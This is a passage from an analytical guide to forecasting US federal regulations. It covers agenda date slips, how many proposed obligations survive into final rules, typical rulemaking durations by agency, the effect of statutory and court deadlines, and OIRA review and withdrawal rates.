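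Five of the 30 rules were still under review on 22 October, so agencies published at most 25 in the quarter for which they had projected all 30. The constant-chance formula implied about four. The check shows that the agencies were too optimistic, but because only the upper limit is known, it doesn't show how much better the formula would have done.

Judging by when the rules reached OIRA, delays arose at different points. The drafts of the stablecoin and cyber incident rules arrived after their projected publication month had ended. The carbon, health privacy and veterans' rules were already under review when the White House posted the agenda on 3 July, but they were still late. The other four reached OIRA during their projected publication month. The health coverage rule, for instance, arrived four days before the end of July.

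The drone rule has the longest delay in the table, but the delay is easy to miss because the rule has two RINs. American Action Forum lists the rule under the Transportation Security Administration's number, 1652-AA80, while OIRA lists it under the Federal Aviation Administration's, 2120-AL82.

Delays can also spoil a forecast of many rules' combined effect. The administration projected $1.5 trillion in regulatory savings for the fiscal year ending in September 2026. By July, agencies had reached about $1.1 trillion, and American Action Forum estimated that the 30 rules would add about $236 billion if they all came out on schedule. Almost $220 billion of that depended on a single fuel economy rule due in September. In early September, according to American Action Forum's *A Dull End to Summer* (2026), savings from the year's final rules were still about $1.1 trillion. The fuel economy rule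 had evidently not come out early, and even a one-month delay would push nearly all of the expected gain into the next fiscal year.

### Does the priority label fit?

A forecaster may rely on an entry's description of the rule as much as on its date. For example, a question about "economically significant" rules depends on a label that the agency chooses before it finishes the rule.

OIRA's September list gives the stage and economic significance of each rule under review, so agenda entries can be compared with it for the eight of American Action Forum's 30 rules that it includes. All eight are listed as final rules, as the agenda had projected. All eight were also "major" in the agenda, but OIRA marked only five as economically significant. It marked two, the drone rule and a fee rule for immigrant investors, as not economically significant, and left the field blank for one.

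The two labels have slightly different definitions, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. Cost estimates alone can't show whether it is one, because a rule can also qualify as economically significant through its wider effects on the economy, including effects that a net cost figure leaves out. American Action Forum puts the investor fee rule's cost at $29.6 million, far below the $100 million threshold. But OIRA lists the stablecoin rule as economically significant even though its estimated savings are only $1.7 million.

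A mismatch in two of seven cases is enough to make a forecast wrong if it counts rules in one category. The forecaster should check which field the question uses and which source will decide the answer. If the question relies on OIRA's classification at publication, the agenda's "major" field is only a rough guide.

### How much of a proposal survives

Even an entry with the right label and date tells a reader little about the rule's exact requirements. Even an agency's published proposal is a poor guide to the final rule's wording. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (March 2026), Leahey, who teaches law at Drexel University, compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions, using Federal Register documents published between 2016 and 2026.

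Leahey's software compared the two versions one obligation at a time. An obligation is a sentence that tells someone what they must, must not or may do, such as "The operator must inspect the equipment", and a long rule can contain hundreds. The software split each one into the actor, the verb that commands or permits, the action and its object, then searched for a match in the other version.

Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable wording. About 13,700 disappeared, and about 2,050 appeared in modified form. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposals. Fewer than 1 percent of the surviving obligations changed in force, for example from "must" to "may".

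By a rough estimate from these figures, half the obligations in the final rules have no recognizable source in the proposals. If the 13,700 lost obligations are 68 percent of those proposed, agencies proposed about 20,000 and kept about 6,400. With the 6,700 new ones, the final rules contain about 13,100.

Leahey argues that the comment process works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing. Leahey may be right, but the method exaggerates the effect because it compares wording, not meaning. If an agency rewrites a sentence heavily enough, the software counts one obligation as removed and another as new, even if companies have to do the same thing. Leahey acknowledges this limit and points out that the software can still match sentences after a good deal of rewording.

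The published totals give an idea of how much it could matter. Suppose that every one of the 6,700 new obligations was really an old one in new words. The survival rate would then be about 65 percent instead of 32:

> (6,400 + 6,700) ÷ 20,000 ≈ 65 percent

The true rate for substance is probably in between, though it could be higher if agencies often merged several proposed sentences into one. The estimate also depends on counting the 2,050 modified obligations among those that survived. If Leahey counted them separately, the upper figure would be about 70 percent, and the share of the final rules that is new would be about two-fifths instead of half.

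Leahey matched the documents partly by docket number, the file number under which an agency collects the papers for a rulemaking. This could be another source of error, because if an agency finalizes one part of a proposal a year before the rest, the delayed part may look like deleted obligations.

Agencies differ widely. Treasury Department rules kept about 57 percent of their proposed obligations, while Interior Department rules kept about 19 percent. Leahey suggests that some agencies may revise their drafts more thoroughly before proposing them, or that some subjects attract more opposition, but the data don't identify the cause. An agency's own rate, where available, is a sensible starting point.

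The average also weights every sentence equally. Many obligations are details, such as which form to use or how long to keep a record, and an agency can drop dozens of them without changing the rule's purpose. The central requirement is probably less likely to be dropped than the average sentence, particularly if Congress has ordered it. For example, the CIRCIA statute sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents, so CISA has little freedom to remove it but more freedom to change which companies must report.

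A rule can therefore arrive without a particular provision from its proposal. For example, if a major rule has a 41 percent chance of arriving within 12 months and an ordinary provision in its proposal has a 32 to 65 percent chance of surviving, the chance that the provision is in a published final rule by then is about 13 to 27 percent.

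## How long a rule takes from first listing to final text

A forecaster can also check a projected date against how long earlier rules took. A study in *Regulation*, the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, found that the median major rule came out 401 days, or about 13 months, after it first appeared in the Unified Agenda. Other studies report averages of two, four or ten years. The results differ largely because the studies start counting at different points and look at different agencies.

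An agency may work on a rule for years before the public hears of it. A study can measure how long that early work takes, the time from the proposal to the final rule, or the time from the first agenda listing to the final rule. These intervals overlap because agencies often list a rule while they are still drafting the proposal, so adding them would count some months twice.

### Thirteen months or two and a half years

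The Cato Institute's study covers 361 major rules that federal agencies issued between 2005 and 2014.

| Time from first listing to publication | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 167 | 46% |
| 1 to 5 years | 154 | 43% |
| 5 to 10 years | 34 | 9% |
| Over 10 years | 6 | 2% |

Agencies issued 22 of these rules without a proposal and before any agenda entry appeared. Excluding them raises the median to 440 days. If all 22 are in the fastest group, excluding them also lowers the share under a year to 43 percent (145 of 339). The 440-day median is better for a forecaster looking at an agenda entry, because a rule that is already listed cannot be one of the 22.

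Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants faster rulemaking, found a much longer average time using the same source. Its president told Congress in Weissman (2016), *Written Testimony of Robert Weissman*, that the 736 economically significant rules agencies began and finished between 1996 and 2016 took an average of 2.4 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* confirms that Public Citizen also counted from the first listing.

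The different years don't explain the gap, because Public Citizen's yearly averages for 2005 to 2014 also come to about 2.4 years. The main reason is probably that one study reports a median and the other an average, which a few very slow rules can pull up a long way. Suppose the four groups in the table took 0.6, 2.3, 7 and 12 years on average. Those durations are invented, but the numbers of rules are real:

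> (167 × 0.6 + 154 × 2.3 + 34 × 7 + 6 × 12) ÷ 361 ≈ 2.1 years

A median of 13 months and an average of more than two years can describe the same set of rules. Each group reports the figure that suits its argument. The Cato study argues that agencies face too few barriers, and Public Citizen argues that the process is broken. The median is the better starting point for a forecast about a single rule, because half of the finished rules had come out within that time.

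According to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), economically significant rules that began with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. Only 51 of the 736 rules had an advance notice. The 24 of these that also needed an analysis of the effects on small businesses took an average of 4.7 years. As Legal Planet points out, the notice may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious. It is still a useful warning sign. The Coast Guard's shipping-lane rule, which also began with an advance notice, would have taken more than six years even if the final text had come out on its projected date.

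Public Citizen also concluded that rulemaking was getting slower. It found that the average time to complete an economically significant rule rose from 2.0 years in 2013 to 3.2 in 2014, 3.4 in 2015 and 3.8 in the first part of 2016. Some of the longer-term rise occurs because the data include only rules that began in 1996 or later, which limits the possible duration to about five years for a rule finished in 2001 and twenty for one finished in 2016. That limit doesn't explain the sudden jump in 2014, but the small number of rules might. Agencies finished only about 37 of these rules a year, so a single 19-year rule, such as the workplace standard on silica dust, raises a typical year's average by about five months.

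### Years of work before the proposal

West (2004), in *Formal procedures, informal processes, accountability and responsiveness in bureaucratic policy making*, studied how public comments affected 42 rules. Nou and Stiglitz report that the proposals for these rules took an average of more than four years to develop. Wagner, Barnes and Peters found a similar average in their study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. The EPA took an average of four years to propose a rule and another 1.5 years to issue the final version, according to Pierce (2012) in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*.

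The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules from four agencies in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work inside the agency to the final rule. The average was just over one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), just over three for the Department of Transportation, five and a half for the EPA and seven for the Food and Drug Administration. For most of the 16, the work before the proposal took at least as long as the work after it. The slowest, a rule on the drug labels that physicians read, took about 13 years, nearly five of them after the proposal.

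GAO picked the 16 rules at random, but only from a few offices, and warns that they aren't representative. The starting dates are also uncertain because they are the agencies' own best estimates, and officials said staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking formally begins.

Drafting a proposal can take four years, yet the median major rule goes from first listing to final text in 13 months. This is partly because the samples differ. West's 42 rules and the EPA's air standards may have been unusually hard, while the Cato study includes many routine payment rules. Agencies also often begin work before they list a rule, as the Cato study acknowledges, so the first listing is a poor measure of how far along a rule is. A rule first listed with a proposal projected within two months has probably already been drafted, while work on one listed shortly after Congress passes a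 law may have barely begun.

### Has procedure slowed rulemaking?

Many legal scholars believe rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies take far too long to finish a rule or avoid rulemaking altogether. If they are right, a forecaster should expect rules with more procedural steps to take longer.

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested this idea in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They measured the time from proposal to final rule, controlling for factors such as deadlines and department budgets. Law professor Cary Coglianese describes the results in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness*. Agencies finished most of the 14,495 rules analyzed, all begun since 1988, well within two years. Rules that went through White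 House review tended to be finished sooner than others, as did rules subject to the three other procedures the Yackees tested. Review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules that took longer than about 21 months.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that White House review delays most rules after the proposal, but it doesn't prove that review speeds them up. The Yackees suggest that agencies pay more attention to the rules that go through review, and those may be the ones they most want to finish.

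*Testing the Ossification Thesis* covered 2,718 final rules from the Department of the Interior that began as proposals between 1950 and 1990. Completion times for rules from 1976 onward differed little from those for earlier rules, which is evidence against the idea that the requirements built up by the mid-1970s had greatly slowed rulemaking. The department finished most rules within a year of the proposal and the vast majority within two.

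Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University and a prominent defender of the ossification thesis, objects that the Yackees started the clock too late. The courts expect a proposal to be close to its final form, so much of the burden falls on the years before it. Using the EPA air study, Pierce estimates that rules finished within two years of the proposal really took six to eight years in total:

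> 2 × (4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 5.3 years before the proposal, plus 2 after it ≈ 7.3 years

The objection is sound, but the estimate is weak because its ratio comes from technically difficult pollution standards. There is little reason to expect the same ratio for grazing permits or hunting seasons. If the work before the proposal took only as long as the work after it, the total would be four years.

Pierce also argues that the Yackees tested the wrong rules. He says ossification affects only high-stakes, controversial rules, about a hundred economically significant ones each year, and that an average over thousands of minor rules would hide it. This is a fair criticism of the Interior study. In 2012, Pierce noted that nobody had measured a large sample of the big rules. The Cato and Public Citizen studies have since partly filled that gap, but their results don't clearly support either side. Almost half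 of the major rules took less than a year from first listing, but one in nine took more than five years.

Pierce also objects to using 1975 as the dividing line. Courts were already imposing heavy requirements in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Supreme Court struck down some of them in 1973 and 1978, so 1975 may not separate an easy period from a hard one. Pierce would rather compare rules from before and after 1906, when Congress began to impose procedures that courts could enforce. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary of the argument contrasts steamboat safety rules that took five years in the 1850s with a single vehicle safety rule that took twenty. We can't tell from two hand-picked cases how long a typical rule took in either period.

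Later work by the Yackees is consistent with their first test. In *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012), they used data on all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedures systematically hamper agencies. The median rulemaking took no more than 12 months, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013). O'Connell (2007) built a separate dataset from the 1983 to 2003 agendas and found that nine of the ten agencies examined closely took less than two years on average.

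There is fairly good evidence that most rules move quickly once an agency has proposed them. Whether procedure lengthens the drafting stage is still an open question, because hardly anyone has measured it. The proposal date is therefore a better starting point for a forecast than the number of procedural steps. A rule still pending two years after its proposal is unusually slow, and the cyber incident rule (CIRCIA) passed that mark in April 2026.

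### Fast and slow agencies

The differences between agencies matter more than the overall average. These figures come from Weissman's testimony and measure the time from first listing to completion.

| Department or agency | Economically significant rules | Average years | Average years, other significant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 27 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Energy | 28 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| EPA | 72 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
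| Homeland Security | 22 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Transportation | 56 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Agriculture | 73 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Commerce | 13 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Health and Human Services | 262 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Education | 27 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| All, including those not shown | 736 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The health department issued more than a third of the economically significant rules. Without its rules, the average would be about 2.8 years instead of 2.4. The department's Medicare agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, had a median of just over one year in the Cato Institute's study, while the EPA's air office typically took two and a half years. The EPA's average in the table is higher partly because its water and waste offices each took more than five years.

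Bigger rules don't always take longer. At Agriculture, Education and the health department, economically significant rules were finished sooner than other significant ones. Many of the largest health rules are yearly payment updates, which leave little room for delay. GAO found that some of the smaller rules it studied took as long as major ones, or longer.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, is the extreme case. In the Cato study, it issued only four major rules in ten years, and they took a decade on average. Public Citizen puts the average for OSHA's economically significant rules at 12.5 years. Claims Journal (2012) reported that a GAO study of OSHA's safety standards found a lower figure, nearly eight years, which was still 50 percent longer than the EPA took. The exact number depends on a handful of rules, but the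 government-wide median is a poor basis for forecasting an OSHA rule.

*Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, an analysis of more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus, finds that agencies hurry rules through when the political climate is favorable and hold them back when it isn't. An agency's past average time may therefore be a poor guide after control of Congress or the White House changes. Carrigan's *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* finds that rules finished more quickly seem more likely to lose in court, which matters when forecasting whether a rule will still be in force at a later date.

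### Why finished rules are a poor guide to unfinished ones

Almost all of these durations, like Groseclose's average slips, leave out the rules that agencies had not finished. In the Interior data, 368 of the 2,792 proposals, or 13 percent, appear to have no matching final rule. Weissman's testimony is an exception. Agencies had completed 18,146 rulemakings in an average of 1.7 years, while another 6,165 were still unfinished after an average of 3.2 years.

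For a new entry, 1.7 years is too low an estimate and 3.2 years is too high, because slow and abandoned rules accumulate among the uncompleted ones.

The Cato study's best example of speed has the same problem, because it counts only finished rules. After Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms and the Affordable Care Act in 2010, agencies issued 61 major final rules under the two laws by the end of 2012. In 2016, Weissman was still complaining about Wall Street reforms that regulators had not finished.

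An invented example shows how much unfinished rules can matter. An agency has listed ten rules at different times. It issued five of them after 6, 10, 14, 20 and 30 months. The other five are still open and have been on the agenda for 12, 18, 24, 36 and 48 months.

The five finished rules took a median of 14 months. Treating the open rules as if the agency had issued them today gives a median of 19 months for all ten, which is still too low because the open rules will take longer. The Kaplan–Meier method used to calculate the arrival rate also works here, with a new step each time the agency issues a rule.

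| Months since listing | Rules still open and followed this long | Rules issued | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 37% |

At 14 months, for example, the agency had already issued two rules, and the open rule listed 12 months ago was too recent to count. One of the remaining seven was issued that month, so the share still open fell from 80 percent to 80 × 6/7, or about 69 percent. The share still open first drops below half at 30 months, the estimated median, which is more than twice the median for the finished rules.

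The estimate is uncertain because only three rules were left at month 30. It also depends on the open rules having the same prospects as other rules that lasted as long. If the agency has given up on some of them without announcing it, even 30 months is too short.

A forecast should also account for how long a rule has already been listed. In the Cato study, 40 of the 361 rules (11 percent) took more than five years. But 167 of the rules were issued within a year, so a rule that has been listed for longer than that should be compared only with the other 194. Of those, 40 (21 percent) took more than five years. The median for all 361 rules was 13 months, but it would be a mistake to expect a rule already listed for 12 months to be issued next month, because that median includes the rules issued within the first year.

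### Durations by interval

The most useful row is usually the one that starts from the agency's latest completed step. Where a study gives only an average, the median is probably shorter. All the figures are for finished rules except West's, which covers the drafting of proposals.

| Interval | Median, or average where stated | Sample | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the proposal | Over 4 years (average) | 42 rules, West | Published 2004 |
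| Work before the proposal | 4 years (average) | 90 EPA air rules, Wagner and colleagues | Published 2011 |
| Proposal to final rule | 1.5 years (average) | The same 90 EPA rules | Published 2011 |
| Proposal to final rule | Under 1 year | 2,718 Interior rules, Yackee and Yackee | 1950–1990 |
| Proposal to final rule | 12 months or less | All federal agencies, Yackee and Yackee | From 1983 |
| Start of agency work to final rule | Just over 4 years (average) | 16 rules, GAO | Issued 2006–2008 |
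| First listing to final rule | 401 days | 361 major rules, Cato Institute | Issued 2005–2014 |
| First listing to final rule, excluding unlisted rules | 440 days | 339 major rules, Cato Institute | Issued 2005–2014 |
| First listing to final rule | 2.4 years (average) | 736 economically significant rules, Weissman | 1996–2016 |
| First listing to final rule, with an advance notice | 4.4 years (average) | 51 economically significant rules, Public Citizen | 1996–2016 |

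## What legal deadlines and White House review tell a forecaster

The two most common reasons to move a forecast away from the base rate are a legal deadline and a rule's arrival at OIRA for White House review. Deadlines set by Congress are a weak sign because agencies miss about half of them, but agencies meet about four in five court deadlines. Unless a new president is taking office, OIRA lets agencies publish about 95 percent of the rules they submit, usually within a few months.

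### Deadlines from Congress

Agencies met 47 percent of the statutory deadlines that Atherley checked in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, published in 2015 by the free-market think tank R Street Institute. Atherley collected the deadlines from Unified Agenda entries for 1995 to 2014 and compared them with the dates agencies acted.

The 47 percent figure covers 2,684 deadlines for proposals and final rules. It leaves out about 1,100 others that lacked usable information. The true share of deadlines met could be anywhere from about a third, if agencies missed all of those, to 63 percent, if they met them all. It is probably below 47 percent, because a rule that never came out has no completion date to check.

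The EPA met 64.5 percent of its statutory deadlines and the Interior Department 63 percent, but the departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met only 39 to 41 percent. Agencies met more than 70 percent of the deadlines that fell in 2000 but less than 35 percent of those in 2011, when many deadlines from the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms came due.

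A statutory deadline doesn't make the agenda's own dates more reliable either. Of the 164 EPA rulemakings that Groseclose followed, 72 had a statutory deadline. For these, the EPA missed projected proposal dates about as often as usual and final dates more often. The same was true of the rules required by the 1990 amendments, which are largely the same rules. The EPA missed the final dates by an average of 165 days, compared with 130 days for all rules, counting projections from both stages. Yet it postponed final dates less often, 52 percent of the time rather than 70 percent. Groseclose infers that the EPA left dates close to the legal deadline on the agenda longer than was realistic because it didn't want to admit in advance that it would be late.

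The deadlines seem to have made the EPA less likely to drop rules. It dropped 9 of the 72 rules with deadlines (12.5 percent) before completion, withdrawing only two outright and merging or replacing the others. It dropped 26 of the 92 rules without deadlines (28 percent). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Congress imposed most of the deadlines in November 1990, so the EPA had only two years to drop many of these rules, compared with three for rules already on the agenda when the study began.

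### Faster and later at the same time

Other studies seem to disagree about whether deadlines make agencies work faster. In their 2008 article *Deadlines in administrative law*, Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines generally speed agencies up but that the effects are "modest". Lavertu and Susan Webb Yackee argue that deadlines increase delay. As Atherley summarizes their argument, agencies facing a deadline set overly optimistic target dates and then miss them.

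Both results can be right because one concerns how long a rule takes and the other concerns how late it is. Suppose an agency with no deadline projects that a rule will take 24 months and issues it after 30. If Congress sets a 12-month deadline, the agency projects 12 months and issues the rule after 24. The rule arrives six months sooner, but it is 12 months late instead of six. These numbers are invented, but Groseclose's EPA data fit the second half of the example.

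Gersen found that deadlines tend to fall on more important rules, which might take longer anyway, so simply comparing rules with and without deadlines could understate how much a deadline speeds up rulemaking. The wording of the law may also affect timing. In Haeder and Yackee's study of the Interior Department, which they summarized in The Regulatory Review, the median time from statute to draft rule was just over a year when Congress delegated narrowly and many years when it delegated broadly. If narrow laws are also more likely to contain deadlines, some of the apparent effect of deadlines may come from clearer instructions.

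MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, used agenda data from 1997 to 2014 and found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Statutory deadlines speed them up further. Yet in Atherley's figures, compliance peaked at 65 percent under divided government, in President Clinton's second term, when Republicans controlled Congress. MacDonald and McGrath also found that Congress is more likely to impose deadlines under unified government, and the wave of deadlines missed in 2011 came largely from laws that a unified government had passed the year before. Agencies may well have worked faster on those rules and still missed very ambitious dates.

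Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, studied every rule in the agenda from 1995 to 2012 that had a statutory deadline. They treat compliance as a management problem, in which an agency has limited capacity and some rules are politically easier to issue than others. They also separate late rules from rules that agencies never issued, which Atherley's single compliance rate doesn't do. Because every rule in their data had a deadline, the study can't show how long those rules would have taken without one.

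These studies suggest that a statutory deadline probably brings a rule forward a little, but they don't support a more precise forecast. In each case, a forecaster can check whether the rule may arrive without a proposal, since Gersen found that rules with deadlines are more likely to be interim final rules. A forecaster can also check whether the statute contains a "hammer", a penalty that applies automatically if the agency is late. In some laws, the hammer puts the proposed version into effect. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, notes that scholars and policymakers have concentrated on such penalties and on court orders as ways to enforce deadlines.

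### Court orders

A missed deadline doesn't automatically lead to a court order. Even without a deadline, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to act "within a reasonable time", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, but judges have no fixed limit for what is reasonable. They weigh any timetable Congress has indicated, dangers to health, the agency's other priorities and the interests that the delay harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*. Because the results are hard to predict, a new lawsuit is weak evidence that a rule is coming, but an order or settlement that sets a date is strong evidence.

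Agencies met nearly 80 percent of just under 600 court deadlines in Atherley's data, a rate about 33 percentage points higher than for statutory deadlines. Part of the gap comes from which agencies had court deadlines. The EPA and the Interior Department had more than 500 of them, and these two also had the best record on statutory deadlines among the ten agencies with the most statutory deadlines. The EPA met nearly 90 percent of its court deadlines, about 25 points more than its statutory ones. There are exceptions, such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which met only 46 percent of its 26 court deadlines.

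When agencies do miss a court deadline, they may not miss it by much. Groseclose found that the EPA missed 5 of 10 projected final dates for rules under court deadlines, by 85 days on average. The typical miss was probably shorter, at six or seven weeks. The study reports a median of 227 days, but that is impossible because the shortest miss was 42 days, and three misses of at least 227 days would raise the average above 150. The reported average, standard deviation and longest miss (252 days) are consistent if the other four misses were between 42 and about 50 days.

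A court ruling sped up OSHA's workplace standard on hexavalent chromium, a toxic metal compound. A union and Public Citizen petitioned for the standard in 1993, and little happened for almost a decade. After a court ruled against OSHA in 2002, the two sides agreed that the agency would propose a rule by October 2004 and issue the final version by late February 2006. OSHA met both dates. Its major rules took a decade on average, so a forecaster who relied on that base rate from 2002 onward would have been badly wrong. The timetable gave OSHA more than three years, and deadlines that an agency has helped to negotiate are probably more realistic than those Congress writes into a bill.

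Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* compares court and statutory deadlines using 72 economically significant EPA rules that reached OIRA between 1995 and 2011. Rules with court deadlines took an average of 506 days from proposal to final text, and rules with statutory deadlines took 814. Only 25 of the rules had statutory deadlines, and their durations varied enormously, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to about 21 months.

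### What happens during White House review

During a review, OIRA gathers comments from other parts of the government and negotiates changes with the agency. It has 90 days, with a possible extension of 30, but this limit isn't a reliable guide to how long a review will take. The HIPAA health privacy rule had been under review for 203 days as of 22 October 2026. Executive Order 12866 lets a review run longer if the head of the agency asks for more time.

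OIRA's website has a dashboard of pending reviews and a search tool that shows when and how each completed review ended. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* explains the main results and collects monthly totals.

| Result | Meaning | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent without change | The agency may publish the draft as submitted | Federal Register |
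| Consistent with change | The agency may publish a revised draft | Federal Register, and the rule's docket for the changes |
| Withdrawn | The agency took the draft back, to revise it or give it up | OIRA's pending list and the next agenda |
| Returned | OIRA sent the draft back with its objections | OIRA's return letter |
| Statutory or judicial deadline | A legal deadline ended the review | Federal Register |

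In 2024, 486 of 554 White House reviews (88 percent) ended as "consistent with change", meaning the draft was changed during review. A leaked draft from before the review is therefore an unreliable guide to the details of the published rule.

The number of pending rules gives a rough idea of how long reviews take:

> average review = rules under review ÷ reviews finished per year × 365 days

OIRA had 147 rules under review at the start of 2024 and 97 at the end, an average of 122. It finished 554 reviews that year, which implies that each took about 80 days. The same calculation gives 65 to 86 days for 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023, and 75 days for the five years together. These estimates rely on the number of rules pending at the turn of each year, which may not be typical, and they mix final rules with proposals and notices. Still, they are close to the EPA's estimate from 1984 and 1985, cited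 by Groseclose, that review added 50 to 100 days to a rule.

White House reviews are shorter for rules with court deadlines. In Porat's EPA data, reviews of final rules averaged 30 days with a court deadline and 53 days with a statutory one, a statistically significant difference. Porat also cites McLaughlin and Ellig, who found shorter reviews for rules with deadlines than for those without.

The White House can also set a deadline. In early 2024, OIRA pushed agencies to finish priority rules early enough that a new Congress could not easily overturn them. It cleared 81 final rules in April and only 4 in May, according to Revesz (2025), who ran OIRA at the time, in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*. A forecaster relying on the average review time would have been too pessimistic in March and much too optimistic in May. The pressure to finish early should be strongest in the last year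 of a presidency.

After the review, the agency still has to publish the rule and observe the waiting period before it takes effect, but agencies don't always follow this procedure. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2023), GAO examined 131 economically significant final rules from President Trump's first term and found that for 37 of them, agencies had violated at least one timing requirement of the Congressional Review Act or had not sent the rule to Congress or GAO as the act requires. A question about when a rule takes effect should therefore use the date in the published text.

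### How often agencies withdraw rules from review

Between October and December 2024, 10 of 154 reviews (6.5 percent) ended in withdrawal, compared with 6 of 400 (1.5 percent) in the first nine months of that year. The table extends the count to January 2026 using Ballotpedia's monthly figures, and shows separately the three months in which a new president took office.

| Period | Reviews finished | Withdrawn | Share |
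|---|---|---|---|
| February–December 2017 | 150 | 7 | 4.7% |
| 2018 | 355 | 23 | 6.5% |
| 2019 | 475 | 27 | 5.7% |
| 2020 | 676 | 35 | 5.2% |
| February–December 2021 | 370 | 23 | 6.2% |
| 2022 | 485 | 24 | 4.9% |
| 2023 | 575 | 21 | 3.7% |
| 2024 | 554 | 16 | 2.9% |
| February–December 2025 | 349 | 15 | 4.3% |
| January 2026 | 52 | 4 | 7.7% |
| **All of the above** | **4,041** | **195** | **4.8%** |
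| January 2017, 2021 and 2025 | 319 | 168 | 52.7% |

(The monthly figures for 2025 add up to one fewer review than Ballotpedia's total for the year.)

Outside those three Januaries, agencies withdrew about one rule in twenty. That rate has been stable, and Groseclose cites 5 percent for the EPA in 1989. The rate was more than ten times higher when a new president took office, so a change of president matters far more than anything in the entry.

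OIRA didn't formally return a single rule in these nine years, but that doesn't mean it approved of every draft, because an agency that expects a rejection can withdraw its draft first. The agency may then revise the draft and resubmit it. A forecaster who sees a withdrawal, as with a recent rule on AI exports, should therefore sharply lower the estimated chance of early publication but still allow for resubmission. The monthly totals don't show how many withdrawn drafts agencies resubmit.

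The 4.8 percent is also an average for all rules, including proposals. It is probably too low for a rule that has been under review for six months, since the easy cases have left review by then.

### Independent agencies since 2025

Until 2025, independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) didn't have to send their rules to OIRA. In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended review to them. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. On 22 May 2025, OIRA finished its first review of an FCC rule since 1982, a proposal on the organizations that certify radio devices, according to Ballotpedia.

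Rulemaking durations for these agencies from before 2025, such as the average of just over a year that GAO found for the SEC, don't include White House review. Two reviews of average length would add about five months, although an agency could save some of that time by consulting OIRA early. A significant SEC rule's absence from OIRA's list, which meant nothing before 2025, now suggests that the rule is not about to appear.

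### How far to move the forecast

A statutory deadline should move the forecast only slightly. About 41 percent of major final-stage rules arrive within 12 months, and agencies met about 47 percent of statutory deadlines. The two figures cover different rules, and the gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty in either. If the deadline is a year away, a forecaster can reasonably add a few points, or more for the EPA, and none for a department that usually misses its deadlines. The deadline should have a larger effect on the chance that the agency eventually drops the rule, perhaps halving it, although that estimate comes from a single EPA program. No study gives a usable rate for a rule whose statutory deadline has already passed.

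For a court deadline, 80 percent is a better starting point than the base rate. The estimate can rise to about 90 percent for the EPA, but should be much lower for an agency with a poor record.

Arrival at OIRA moves the forecast most. If a rule has the same chance of leaving review each day, the average review lasts 75 days and 95 percent of reviews end without a withdrawal, then:

> chance of clearance within *t* days = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−*t*/75))

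| Time from now | Chance of clearance, rule at OIRA | Chance of publication, average final-stage rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31% | 4% |
| 3 months | 66% | 12% |
| 6 months | 86% | 23% |

The last column comes from Copeland's cohort of major rules. The columns measure slightly different things because publication comes some time after clearance, but that delay is small compared with the gap between the columns. The formula is too optimistic for a rule that has already waited for months, and it doesn't apply when a new president is about to take office.

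A rule's absence from OIRA's list also helps a forecaster. The 4 percent monthly chance is an average that includes rules already under review, so the chance must be lower for a significant rule that the agency hasn't yet submitted, even if the agenda gives next month as the publication date. Rules with court deadlines are the main exception, because OIRA can review them quickly.

On 10 November 2026, the cyber incident rule (CIRCIA) was 13 months past its statutory deadline and had been under OIRA review for 40 days. The missed deadline suggests that CISA is unlikely to abandon the rule, but it is almost no help in predicting the date. OIRA's 90-day review period was due to end on 30 December, and the formula gives a 46 percent chance that the rule will clear review by then.

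## Withdrawn and vanished rules, and what a new president changes

The arrival rates in the earlier sections apply while the president who approved an agenda is still in office. A change of president can stop hundreds of planned rules. Between President Biden's last agenda and the first of President Trump's second term, agencies withdrew 402 rulemakings and set aside more than 500 others. In the months before a new president takes office, agencies publish two to three times as many of the largest rules as usual.

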